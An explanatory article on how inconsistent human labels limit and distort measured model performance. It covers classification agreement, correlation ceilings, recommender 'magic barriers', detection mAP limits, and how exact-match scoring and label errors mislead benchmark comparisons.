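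Systematic differences between annotators widened the model's lead. Suppose a strict annotator marks the worst 40% of comments as toxic and a lenient one marks only the worst 20%. They disagree on 20% of comments. A model trained on both annotators' labels that marks the worst 30% disagrees with each of them on only 10%. The model agrees with each annotator more than they agree with each other because its cutoff falls between theirs, even if it is no better at judging toxicity.

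The model did worse when it lacked information the annotators had. In some runs the annotators also used a second number that the model could not see, as when a person hears a speaker's tone on a call but the model has only the transcript. When this number had half the weight of the first, the model agreed with the annotators less than they agreed with each other in 6 of 18 combinations. A model that always gave its best guess fell short of human agreement only once in the whole experiment, when the annotators shared one standard, applied it very consistently and relied on the hidden number.

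The 46 out of 54 doesn't estimate how often real models beat human agreement, because Richie and colleagues picked the weights of the hidden number so that both outcomes would occur, and real models can lack information in many more ways. They also acknowledge that the results may look obvious. The simulation is useful mainly because it shows that a model doesn't have to be perfect to beat human agreement, even when the annotators reach a respectable kappa of 0.61.

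### When low agreement still predicts low scores

Models still tend to score lower when human agreement is low. In the simplest simulation, the model tended to score higher in runs where the annotators happened to agree more, with a correlation of 0.48. When an annotator gives the typical answer, it tends to match both the model's answer and the other annotator's. Richie and colleagues suspect that this correlation, together with the weakness of most earlier models, made human agreement look like a cap on model scores.

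The pattern also appears in real data. For *Relation between Agreement Measures on Human Labeling and Machine Learning Performance*, Passonneau, Lippincott and colleagues (2008) had seven people label passages about art history and trained classifiers on their labels. On average, the classifiers did better on the categories where the seven agreed more. But a classifier's score on one person's labels did not depend on how good that person's labelling was. One likely reason is that a model can learn a consistent habit whether or not it is a good one.

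Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, used 15 algorithms to predict how particular people would rate texts in 46 datasets. The predictions were worse for annotators who disagreed more with the others, and giving the algorithms more ratings did not significantly help. The study's disagreement score does not separate unusual opinions from careless work. If the disagreement comes mainly from differences of opinion, a model's high average score can hide poor predictions for people with minority views.

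### A model that may have learned one team's judgement

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. TUAB is a collection of 2,993 EEGs from Temple University Hospital, each labelled normal or abnormal. Between 2017 and 2020, the best published accuracy on it rose only from 85.4% to 89.8%. One research group suggested a ceiling near 90%, because that is roughly how often experts agree in routine practice. In *Reaching the ceiling?*, Kiessner, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy levelled off at 85% to 87% as they added training data and enlarged their networks. They also named imperfect agreement between experts as a possible cause.

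In the same year, *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (Zhu, Kandasamy and colleagues, 2024) reported 99.0% accuracy. Earlier systems typically cut a recording into short windows, trained on each window as if it had the whole recording's label, and averaged the outputs. Averaging can miss an abnormal recording because only a few minutes of it may be abnormal. Zhu and colleagues trained a second model to classify the recording from all the window outputs together. This raised one network's accuracy from 85.3% to 99.0%, with two or three errors per run on 276 test recordings. The earlier plateau was due to the method rather than the labels.

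Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to how TUAB was labelled. They say that a panel of interpreters settled each label by consensus, and that a model can learn to reproduce one team's judgement, whereas published agreement rates compare clinicians who work separately. They also tested the method on a larger and more varied dataset, with labels taken from clinicians' reports. It reached about 87%, within the 82% to 88% agreement between experts reported in earlier studies, and they consider this close to the ceiling. By the square-root rule, though, agreement in that range allows a ceiling of up to about 94%, so models may still be able to improve.

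The "one team" explanation is in some doubt. According to *Is Limited Participant Diversity Impeding EEG-based Machine Learning?* (2025), software extracted the labels from neurologists' reports and students checked them. If so, the labels reflect the judgement of whichever neurologists wrote the reports, and the choice of recordings may explain more of the 99%. Some later results on TUAB look much lower but do not test the claim. For example, *CSBrain* (2025) reports a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on normal and abnormal cases) of 81.7%, but it scores ten-second pieces of a recording separately.

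### Can agreement prove that a model is better than people?

In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) try to show, without knowing any of the correct answers, that a model is more accurate than the people who labelled its test data. To do this, they need an upper bound on people's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's.

The bound on people starts from the fact that two annotators who are both right must agree. If each is right with probability *a*, independently of the other, both are right with probability $a^2$, so human agreement is at least $a^2$ and

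$$a \le \sqrt{\text{human agreement}}$$

Xu and colleagues prove this for the average accuracy of a group. The annotators need not be independent, as long as one being right never makes another less likely to be right. At the 78.1% agreement in the worked example, the average annotator can be right at most 88.4% of the time.

Errors that a model shares with the panel raise its rate of agreement with the panel label, and panel errors that the model avoids lower it. Xu and colleagues assume that when the panel is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the panel's mistake. The agreement rate is then a lower bound on the model's true accuracy. If this rate exceeds the square root of human agreement, the model is, on these assumptions, more accurate than the average annotator.

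On SNLI, a test of 10,000 sentence pairs each labelled by five annotators, the upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy was 87.9%, and the best model considered matched 91.9% of the panel labels. Xu and colleagues were more than 99.9% confident that it beat the average annotator. On a smaller sentiment test with two classes, the best model matched 97.1% against a bound of 93.9%, but their confidence was only 62%. With five sentiment classes, no model reached the bound.

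These certificates depend on two assumptions, which Xu and colleagues could check only on two artificial tasks with known answers. Ten annotators named the most common colour or shape in each of 100 computer-generated images. Both assumptions held. Among the shape labels that people got wrong, for instance, a weak model was right 57.9% of the time and a strong one 89.5%. But these models had learned from other generated images, not from the annotators' answers. Models for sentence pairs and sentiment usually learn from people's labels, so they can pick up the annotators' mistakes.

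The certificate can then be wrong. In an invented case, 80% of two-label items are easy, and annotators get 99% of them right. The other 20% are misleading, and 80% of annotators get them wrong. Human agreement is 92.0%, so the bound on people is 95.9%. A model that always gives the most popular answer matches the majority of five annotators on about 98.8% of items, so it passes. But it is wrong on every misleading item, so its true accuracy is 80%, below the average annotator's 83.2%.

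Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of trustworthy answers to check the assumptions, and using more annotators than there are classes, though their own five-class sentiment test had three annotators. Even a valid certificate compares the model only with a randomly chosen annotator, not with the best annotator or the panel as a whole.

### What a score above human agreement means

In the worked example, a good model should score between 78% and 85% on single-annotator labels. A score in that range means the model gives the typical answer more reliably than another annotator would. This helps it predict what people will say, but it is weak evidence that the model is right more often than they are.

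A model can also agree closely with people on a coarse scale while missing finer distinctions they make. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a language model and a person judged 50 corrections on a five-level scale. When the labels were reduced to yes or no, the model's kappa with the person was 0.76, higher than the 0.68 between two people. But the model never used two of the five labels, both of which the people did use. With only 50 items, the 0.08 difference could also be due to chance.

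A fairer comparison replaces one expert with the model and checks whether agreement within the group changes. *Scaling convolutional neural networks* applies this test to a detector of seizures in newborn babies and finds no significant difference in kappa, with changes below 0.094. The test avoids comparing a panel score with a pairwise one, although the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the model and the experts are equivalent. It also measures only whether the model agrees with the experts. *Automated Video-EEG Analysis in Epilepsy Studies* (2025) notes that experts agree so little on sleep staging that a model closer to their labels may not be more useful in practice.

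Deciding whether a model is better than people requires evidence that doesn't come from the annotators, such as how a patient's illness later developed. Xu and colleagues trace this kind of research to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 compared experts' informal predictions with those of simple formulas. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg found that a model trained only to imitate experts' predictions could do better than the experts on new cases. Like the most-common-label model, it kept their usual judgement and dropped their inconsistency, but Goldberg could check the predictions against something other than the experts' opinions.

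## What is the ceiling for ratings and for outlines drawn on images?

The models in the previous sections mostly answered with categories, which either matched the label or did not. Other tasks ask for a number, such as how safe a street looks on a scale from 1 to 5, or for an outline around an object in a photograph. Exact matches are rare in these tasks, so researchers measure whether the model's ratings rise and fall with people's, how far apart the ratings are, or how much the outlines overlap. Inconsistent labels limit how well a model can score on all three measures. On each, a model that gives the typical answer can agree with one annotator more closely than a second annotator does.

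### The highest possible correlation

A correlation runs from −1 to 1. It reaches 1 when the model's ratings rise in a straight line with people's ratings, even if every model rating is one point too high.

Suppose annotator *j* gives item *i* the rating

$$y_{ij} = \tau_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where τ is the average rating that the whole group of annotators would give the item, and ε is this annotator's departure from it. Let $\sigma_\tau^2$ be the variance of τ across items and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance of the errors. Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that reflects real differences between items:

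$$R = \frac{\sigma_\tau^2}{\sigma_\tau^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

A perfect model predicts τ for every item. The errors are unrelated to τ, so the covariance between the model's predictions and one annotator's ratings is simply $\sigma_\tau^2$. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

$$\frac{\sigma_\tau^2}{\sigma_\tau\sqrt{\sigma_\tau^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}} = \sqrt{R}$$

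Psychologists call this effect attenuation. It shrinks the scores of imperfect models by the same factor, so a model that correlates at 0.8 with τ correlates at 0.8 × √*R* with the ratings. Two annotators' ratings correlate at only *R*, because both sets contain errors. The ceiling for correlations is exactly the square root of human agreement if the errors are independent, whereas the ceiling for categories lies somewhere between human agreement and its square root.

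Averaging the ratings of *k* annotators divides the error variance by *k*. Putting $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/k$ into the definition of reliability gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

If a single annotator has a reliability of 0.5, the reliability of three averaged annotators is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, and the ceiling rises from 0.71 to 0.87:

| Annotators averaged | Reliability | Highest possible correlation |
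|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Reliability depends on the items as well as the annotators. If the annotators' errors and the items' averages both have a standard deviation of one point, *R* is 0.5. If the same annotators make errors of the same size on items whose averages have a standard deviation of only half a point, *R* falls to 0.2 and the ceiling to 0.45. A ceiling measured on one test set therefore doesn't carry over to another. Mistakes that all the annotators share don't lower the ceiling, because they become part of τ.

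### How safe a street looks

In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that suggests walking routes that feel safer. An AI model writes a description of each street photograph, and a classifier uses it to sort the place into low, neutral or high perceived risk. To test the system, they collected 3,669 ratings of 494 photographs of Huddersfield, a town in northern England. Participants imagined standing in each place and rated how safe they would feel from 1 to 5. Two people who rated the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average. The predicted classes had a correlation of only 0.262 with the average ratings.

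To find out how much of the shortfall came from the ratings, Parkinson and colleagues randomly split each photograph's ratings into two halves, averaged each half, and correlated the two sets of averages. Over 2,000 random splits, the mean correlation was 0.356. This is the reliability of half the ratings, so the Spearman–Brown formula with *k* = 2 gives the reliability of all of them:

$$\frac{2\times 0.356}{1+0.356} \approx 0.525$$

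The system's correlation of 0.262 is 35% of the published ceiling of 0.737. The ceiling should be 0.725, the square root of 0.525, but the correction barely changes the result. It matters more that the system chooses among only three classes, while the ceiling assumes a model that can predict any value. Sorting normally distributed scores into three equal groups preserves a correlation of about 0.89 with the original scores, so even a perfect three-class system would reach only about 0.65. That is still far above the system's result.

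A second version of the system raised the average F1 across classes from 0.584 to 0.840 on the benchmark that Parkinson and colleagues used for development. On the Huddersfield ratings it scored 0.250, no better than the first version. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that the same external constraint may limit both versions. Noise in the ratings can't be the main constraint, because both scores are so far below the ceiling. Their other explanation, that both versions learned from just 49 photographs taken in a different country under a different procedure, is more convincing.

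They also estimated the reliability of a single rating at 0.138, which would make the ceiling about 0.37 with one rating per photograph, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. The calculation assumes that every photograph had 7.4 ratings, the average, but 16 photographs had about 64 each and the rest about 5.5. Using 5.5 puts the reliability of a single rating closer to 0.17, so somewhat fewer ratings would reach a given ceiling.

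Unequal numbers of ratings can also distort comparisons between groups of people. The system's correlation was 0.261 with the ratings of participants who identified as women or girls and 0.138 with those of the other participants, a difference that was not statistically significant. The first group gave 2,374 ratings and the second 1,263. If each group had spread its ratings evenly over the photographs, the ceilings would be roughly 0.66 and 0.54, which would account for part of the gap.

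### A typical person or a perfect model

Papers often report a "noise ceiling" for correlations, but the term covers several quantities. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) report two of them in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*. They asked 304 people in the United States how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has a given feature, such as "a chiseled jawline". Each combination of feature and gender received about 17 ratings on a seven-point scale. Wan and colleagues then asked 16 language models the same questions and correlated the models' answers with the average human ratings.

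One reference value is the leave-one-rater-out correlation, which correlates each annotator's ratings with the average of everyone else's, then averages the results over annotators. It measures how well a typical person predicts the rest of the panel. The other is the square root of the intraclass correlation. The intraclass correlation estimates the reliability of the panel's average by comparing how much ratings vary between items and within them, and its square root estimates how well a perfect model could predict that average.

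The two values can be far apart because the typical person's own errors lower the leave-one-rater-out figure:

$$r_{\text{leave-one-out}} \approx \sqrt{R}\times\sqrt{R_{k-1}}$$

With 17 annotators and a single-annotator reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation between one annotator's ratings and the panel's average is 0.71 × 0.97, or about 0.69, while the ceiling for a perfect model is 0.97. A model that scores 0.80 therefore predicts the panel's average better than a typical annotator does but still has a lot of room to improve.

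Wan and colleagues call both values ceilings, but a model can exceed the leave-one-rater-out value for the same reason that it can exceed human agreement. Many of the models they tested exceeded or came close to that value on the ratings for women and non-binary people. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.669 with the human ratings. Noise doesn't explain why the models did worse on the ratings for men, since raters were less consistent about non-binary people than about men. Wan and colleagues note that chance can push a score above even the perfect-model ceiling when the set of ratings is small.

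Sometimes the aim is to predict individual people's judgments instead of a panel's average. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) asked people to order six pairs of faces at a time by how different the two faces in each pair looked. Twelve people judged each set of faces. The best prediction for all of them would be the typical ordering in the wider population, which nobody knows, so Guo and colleagues calculated upper and lower bounds on how well it could predict the twelve people's orderings.

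The upper bound comes from comparing each person's ordering with the average of all twelve. It is too high because that average includes the person's own answers. The lower bound comes from comparing each person's ordering with the average of the other eleven. It is too low because eleven people give only a rough estimate of the typical ordering. With ordinary correlations, twelve annotators and a reliability of 0.5, the bounds would be about 0.68 and 0.74, and the true ceiling would be 0.71.

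The lower bound is the same kind of leave-one-rater-out correlation that Wan and colleagues use. They read it as how well one person predicts the group, while Guo and colleagues read it as how well the group predicts one person. A perfect model scores at least as high under either reading. The ceiling for such a model is 0.71 against one person and 0.96 against the average of twelve, so a reported noise ceiling means little unless the paper says whether the model had to predict one person or an average.

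In the experiment with computer-generated faces seen from the front, all six neural networks that Guo and colleagues tested scored below the ceiling. On randomly chosen faces, no network was significantly better than another. When the researchers selected faces on which the networks disagreed, the networks' scores differed clearly, and even the best network fell further below the ceiling. A score close to the ceiling on randomly chosen items can therefore hide errors that harder items would reveal.

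### The lowest possible error, or "magic barrier"

Recommender systems predict how a user will rate a film or a product. Researchers often score them by root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. A lower RMSE is better, so noise in the ratings creates a floor instead of a ceiling.

A recommender system predicts ratings for identified users, so the noise comes from each user's inconsistency, not from stable differences in taste between users. Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, treat every rating as the user's expected rating of the item plus a random error. If the error has a standard deviation of σ, a model that predicts every expected rating perfectly still has an RMSE of σ. They call this minimum RMSE the "magic barrier".

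*The Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, by Bellogín, Said and de Vries, traces the idea of a ceiling to a film recommendation service that Hill and colleagues ran by email. Hill and colleagues argued that the square root of the correlation between a person's first and second ratings was the best any prediction could achieve. This is the attenuation result, using people's agreement with themselves instead of with each other. Herlocker and colleagues later introduced the term "magic barrier" when they asked whether recommender systems were approaching such a limit.

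For a model that is not perfect, the squared errors add up. Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error*, show that the expected squared error on a rating is σ² + Δ², where Δ is the distance between the prediction and the user's expected rating. If σ is 0.70 and Δ is 0.30 on every item, the RMSE is

$$\sqrt{0.70^2+0.30^2} \approx 0.76$$

Halving the model's own error from 0.30 to 0.15 would lower the RMSE only to 0.72. When most of the RMSE comes from noise in the human labels, even large improvements in a model barely change it. Essay-scoring researchers use a measure called PRMSE to remove the effect of this noise when they compare models.

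To estimate σ, researchers ask people to rate the same items again. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the difference between the ratings is σ² + σ² = 2σ², so the ratings differ by √2σ, as a root-mean-square value. A perfect model differs from each rating by only σ, because it has no error of its own. The same holds for two annotators with independent errors of size σ:

| Comparison | Root-mean-square difference | With σ = 0.70 |
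|---|---|---|
| Two ratings of the same item | √2σ | 0.99 |
| Perfect model and one rating | σ | 0.70 |

If re-ratings differ by 0.99, the barrier is 0.70. A model with an RMSE of 0.85 predicts users' ratings better than their own earlier ratings do, but it has not reached the barrier.

In 2011, 306 users of Moviepilot, a German film recommendation site, gave new ratings to films drawn at random from those they had already rated, which produced 6,299 pairs of old and new ratings. The two papers that describe this study calculate the barrier differently, and neither calculation gives σ. Bellogín and colleagues use the root-mean-square difference between the old and new ratings, which is √2σ and therefore too high. Said and Bellogín measure how far each rating is from the pair's average. With only two ratings, this gives σ/√2, which is too low.

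On the same data, the first formula gives a barrier twice as high as the second. For re-ratings that differ by 0.99, the first gives 0.99 and the second gives 0.50, but the correct value is 0.70. Said and Bellogín regard any improvement below the barrier as probable overfitting, where the model has learned noise. A researcher could therefore dismiss real progress by using the higher figure, or expect impossible improvements by using the lower one.

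Even the correct formula assumes that the errors in the two ratings are independent. People who remember their first rating may repeat it, which makes the barrier look too low. If someone's taste has changed between the two ratings, the difference includes more than random error, and the barrier looks too high. Said and Bellogín count changes of taste as noise for convenience.

Since few datasets contain repeated ratings, Bellogín and colleagues tried to predict each user's barrier from ordinary ratings. They measured how steady a user's ratings were within a film genre, expecting users with steady tastes to be more consistent. Steadiness had a correlation of −0.40 with the barrier, so users with steadier ratings tended to have lower barriers. But steadiness across all films predicted the barrier slightly better, with a correlation of −0.43. The measure may partly reflect how much of the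 scale people use. Someone who gives almost every film four stars is both consistent and easy to predict, even if those ratings reveal little about what the person likes.

Noisy ratings can also change which system looks best. Jasberg and Sizov had people rate film trailers several times, and only 35% always gave the same answer to a trailer. They then compared three simple predictors: the average of a person's ratings of the trailer, the person's first rating, and a constant 3. The ranking depended on which ratings they used for scoring, and the first-rating predictor could come out best or worst. This was partly built into the comparison, since that predictor is always perfect on the first round. Still, if two systems have nearly equal RMSEs, a new round of ratings from the same users may reverse their order.

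### Outlines and boxes around objects

An object detector draws a box around each object in a photograph, names its category and gives a confidence score. Researchers usually score detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which counts a box as correct if its category is right and it overlaps enough with a box in the reference labels. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the required overlap is a tolerance band.

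To calculate mean average precision (mAP), an evaluator goes through the detector's boxes for each category from most to least confident. After each box, the evaluator records precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of labelled objects found so far. The area under the curve of precision against recall is the average precision for that category. The usual version of mAP averages this over all categories and ten overlap thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95.

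In *Label Convergence*, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst estimated the highest mAP that inconsistent labels allow. They used 5,000 photographs that two people had annotated independently, taken from LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 object categories. They treated one person's boxes as predictions and the other's as reference labels, swapping the roles at random, and calculated the mAP on 1,000 samples of 500 photographs. The average was 65.1, and they took the 95% interval, 62.6 to 67.5, as the limit. The best detector, Co-DETR, scored 66.8 on the same collection of photographs. For outlines that follow an object's shape, the interval was 57.3 to 62.2 and the best model scored 60.2. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst concluded that models were now capable enough for object detection and that label quality was holding back progress.

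However, the method measures agreement between humans, and a detector that draws the typical box can exceed it. Suppose two annotators mark the same object with boxes of the same height and left edge, one 96 pixels wide and the other 104. The boxes overlap by 96/104, or 0.92, and fail the 0.95 threshold. A detector's box with the same height and left edge but a width of 100 pixels overlaps each of them by 0.96 and passes against both.

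Human annotators are also at a disadvantage because they don't rank their boxes by confidence. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst gave every human box a confidence of 0.99. A detector can add doubtful boxes at low confidence and gain recall without lowering the precision of its confident boxes. An annotator who finds 80% of the objects in a category, with 80% of the boxes correct, gets an average precision of about 64 out of 100. This disadvantage probably makes the estimated limit too low as well.

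The interval's width is also misleading, because it describes how much the score varies between samples of 500 photographs, and the full set has 5,000. If the variation shrinks with sample size in the usual way, the interval for the full set would be about 64.3 to 65.9, and Co-DETR's 66.8 would be above it. The best detector may therefore already score above the level at which these annotators agree with each other, which would leave the real ceiling unknown.

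Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst mention that a model can also exceed their limit by learning an unwritten convention that most annotators follow, such as including the drawer when they outline a cupboard. LVIS doesn't record who annotated which photograph, so nobody can check whether this happened.

Their conclusion that models are capable enough also goes further than the LVIS result supports. They estimated limits for two smaller datasets in which three or more people had annotated many of the images. Since mAP compares only two sets of boxes, they measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha and converted it to mAP with a straight line fitted to other data. The line is a rough guide, because it predicts an mAP of 103 for perfect agreement, when the maximum is 100. For TexBiG, a dataset of historical document pages, the estimated limit was 80.3 to 83.5 and the best model scored 49.8. For VinDr-CXR,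 a dataset of chest X-rays, the estimated limit was 44.1 to 50.1 and the best model scored 31.4. On both datasets, better models could raise the score considerably without any change to the labels.

A follow-up paper, *KαLOS finds Consensus* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2026), repeats that current models fall within the LVIS interval and reports none above it. The paper's poster shows the best LVIS scores over time levelling off at the estimated limit. A plateau there would be consistent with a ceiling, but detectors could also have stalled near the level of human agreement for other reasons. The paper describes the limit as a proxy for human-level performance, which is more accurate than calling it an upper bound.

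The follow-up mainly contributes a better measure of agreement, KαLOS, which, unlike mAP, accounts for matches that happen by chance. KαLOS first matches boxes from different annotators that refer to the same object, recording "no object" for anyone who did not mark an object that others marked. It then calculates Krippendorff's alpha on the resulting table. In simulations, agreement stayed high when one annotator out of six followed a different convention and fell noticeably when the six split into two equal groups. This could help researchers find the conflicting conventions that make a ceiling hard to estimate, but only in datasets where several people annotated the same images.

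## When does exact-match scoring mislead?

Exact-match scoring can mislead even when scores are well below the ceiling set by noisy labels. It can rank the worse of two models first or make a large difference between them look small.

### Near misses and gross errors count the same

Suppose two models rate the severity of a disease on a scale from 1 to 5, and a clinic compares their ratings with the reference labels:

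| | Exact | One step off | Two or more steps off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| **Model B** | 45% | 53% | 2% |

A beats B by ten points on exact match, although A is off by two or more steps for 30% of patients and B for only 2%. Which model is better depends on how much worse a larger miss is than a one-step miss. If a one-step miss has a penalty of 1 and a larger miss has a penalty of *c*, A's average penalty per patient is 0.15 + 0.30*c* and B's is 0.53 + 0.02*c*, so B is better whenever *c* is above about 1.36. Exact match penalizes all misses equally (*c* = 1), which few clinics would accept if a larger miss could mean sending a severe case home.

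Some of B's near misses may not be mistakes. Annotators often differ by one step on ordered scales, so even a model that gives the typical rating will often be one step away from a single annotator's label. Annotator disagreement is usually less likely to explain a miss of two or more steps.

*WirelessBench* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a strict scoring rule with a tolerant one on wireless network problems. Formulas and simulations supply the correct answers, so the comparison shows the effect of the scoring rule without human label noise. The strict rule accepted a number only if it was within 0.1% of the correct one. The tolerant rule gave full or partial credit for close numbers and none for answers with the wrong unit or order of magnitude.

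| Method | Tolerant rule | Strict rule | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline with calculation tools | 84.6% | 79.1% | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o, prompted directly | 68.0% | 51.8% | 16.2 |

The pipeline lost less because it did its arithmetic with software, while many of GPT-4o's answers were close but not exact. For example, a channel 6.92 MHz wide that carries 1.91 bits per second per hertz has a rate of 13.2172 megabits per second. If the answer key kept every digit, the strict rule would fail an answer of 13.2 megabits per second, which is off by 0.13%, and also an answer of 13.2 kilobits per second, which is wrong by a factor of 1,000. Tong and colleagues found that 23% of GPT-4o's errors were confusions of units or magnitudes, which an engineer would want to know about first.

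The two highest-scoring methods kept their places under both rules. Lower in the ranking, an automatically designed agent called ADAS trailed GPT-4o by 5.7 points under the tolerant rule but led it by 0.3 under the strict one, although the paper's ranking does not show this reversal. The pipeline's lead over GPT-4o is weak evidence of better reasoning, because the benchmark's makers built the pipeline and it could query a signal simulator that GPT-4o could not use.

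### Random label errors shrink real differences

By the observed-accuracy formula, a five-point lead between two models shrinks to four when 10% of two-option labels are wrong at random. For any error rate ε, subtracting one model's observed accuracy from the other's gives

$$\text{observed difference} = (1-2\varepsilon)\times\text{true difference}$$

The same lead therefore shrinks to three points at 20% label error and two at 30%.

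Only the items on which two models disagree can separate them. Suppose that on a test of 1,000 items the better model alone is right on 80 and the weaker model alone is right on 30. They give the same answer on the other 890, so a wrong label there changes both scores equally. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the better model gets credit for about 72 of the 80 items it got right and 3 of the 30 it got wrong, or 75 in total. The weaker model gets credit for about 27 + 8 = 35. The better model's lead falls from 50 items to 40, but the models still disagree on 110 items, so chance affects the result as much as before.

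A test with noisy labels therefore needs about 1/(1−2ε)² times as many items to detect the same lead. That is 1.6 times at 10% error, 2.8 times at 20% and 6.3 times at 30%. With 200 items in the same proportions, the lead would be statistically significant at the 5% level if the labels were clean, but not if 10% of them were wrong.

The lead shrinks less when there are many possible labels. With ten labels and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, a 10% label error rate reduces the five-point lead to about 4.4 points.

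An error rate of 10% is realistic for human labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates for several sets of human labels for the small photographs in CIFAR-10. In one set, 5.1% of labels are wrong when each image gets the label of one randomly drawn annotator. In another, the error rate ranges from 9.0% to 40.2% depending on how the researchers chose among several annotators' labels, with the highest rate coming from deliberately taking the worst label for each image.

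### Uncertain items hide skill

Random label errors spread evenly over a test shrink every difference in measured accuracy between models by the same factor. But real label uncertainty is usually concentrated in some items, and those items may contribute almost nothing to a comparison between models.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, studied this with 500 chest X-rays from a Stanford dataset called CheXpert. Five radiologists had independently marked whether each X-ray showed each of nine findings, and their majority vote became the panel label. The study then scored three other radiologists and four AI models against the panel labels, separating the X-rays on which the panel had split 3–2, voted 4–1 or been unanimous. These are the accuracies for two findings, with the three radiologists' scores averaged:

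| Finding | Panel vote | X-rays | Radiologists | Gemini 3 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices, such as tubes | 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 5 |
| | 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 13 |
| | 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 26 |
| Enlarged heart | 3–2 | 142 | 66% | 63% | 3 |
| | 4–1 | 196 | 79% | 72% | 7 |
| | 5–0 | 162 | 98% | 91% | 7 |

Gemini 3 was much worse than the radiologists at spotting support devices, but the gap in scores was small on X-rays with split votes. Elangovan and colleagues explain this by comparing a radiologist to a biased coin. If three of five radiologists choose a label, another with the same training will choose it about 60% of the time. Random guessing matches the majority label 50% of the time, so a trained radiologist scores about ten points higher than chance on these X-rays, compared with nearly fifty points higher on unanimous ones.

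Exact-match scoring also distorts comparisons between models. Gemini 2.5 appeared slightly better than its successor, Gemini 3, on X-rays where the labelers split 3–2, while Gemini 3 was ahead on those where they were unanimous.

Elangovan and colleagues go too far when they extend the 60% to any classifier. It applies to someone who votes as the panel did, and the best possible model can score higher. Suppose 75% of all radiologists would mark a finding as present. A panel of five will then split 3–2 about 35% of the time. On those X-rays, another radiologist matches the panel label 62.5% of the time, but a model that always gives the answer most radiologists would give matches it 75% of the time. Split votes therefore make skill hard to measure, but they don't reduce every model's score to that of a guesser.

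Scores fall further when the test uses F1 and few items are positive. Let *m* be the share of X-rays that the panel marked positive and *p* the probability that a radiologist matches the panel label. Out of *N* X-rays, the radiologist correctly marks *mpN* as positive and makes (1−*p*)*N* errors, counting misses and false alarms together. F1 is twice the number of correct positives, divided by that same number plus the errors:

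$$F_1 = \frac{2mp}{2mp + 1 - p}$$

The number of errors does not depend on *m*, but the number of correct positives falls as *m* falls. A radiologist who matches the panel 90% of the time has an accuracy of 90% however many X-rays are positive, but an F1 of 0.90 when half are positive, 0.64 when a tenth are and 0.15 when one in a hundred is.

The effect is large enough to distort the study's headline comparison. For an enlarged heart, the radiologists had an overall F1 of 0.68 and Gemini 3 had 0.66. On the unanimous X-rays, the radiologists had 0.70 and Gemini 3 fell to 0.35, but only six of those 162 X-rays (3.7%) were positive. The published figures fit a model that found four of the six and raised 13 false alarms, so getting two or three more X-rays right or wrong would change its F1 considerably. The seven-point gap in accuracy is a steadier measure.

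Earlier studies had reported that AI models read these X-rays about as well as experts, with F1 scores of 0.60 for the models and 0.62 for the experts over five findings. Elangovan and colleagues suspect that uncertain labels produced some of that apparent equality. How much of a gap uncertain labels can hide depends on the mix of certain and uncertain items. For support devices, the panel was unanimous on 345 of 500 X-rays, and the overall accuracy showed a 21-point gap without any breakdown.

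### Wrong labels can reverse the ranking

Random errors leave the better model ahead on average, but a worse model that has learned the annotators' systematic errors can overtake it. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* is an early demonstration. It found wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. On the mislabelled items, larger models matched the original labels more often than smaller ones did but matched the corrected labels less often, apparently because they had learned the labelling mistakes.

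Recent audits of language-model benchmarks have found the same kind of reversal. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, returned to the task of deciding which of a word's dictionary meanings a sentence uses. They took each system's answers for 4,861 words and scored the same answers against three versions of the labels:

| Reference labels | SANDWiCH | GPT-5.5 |
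|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| Corrected in 2022 | 86.1% | 91.8% |
| Corrected again in 2026 | 85.2% | 95.6% |

SANDWiCH, a system trained for this task, leads on the original labels and trails by more than ten points on the latest ones. Its score falls with each correction, which suggests that it learned some of the labeling habits that the corrections removed. For example, one original label gave "the past week" the sense of seven days starting on a Sunday, but three lexicographers independently chose "any period of seven consecutive days".

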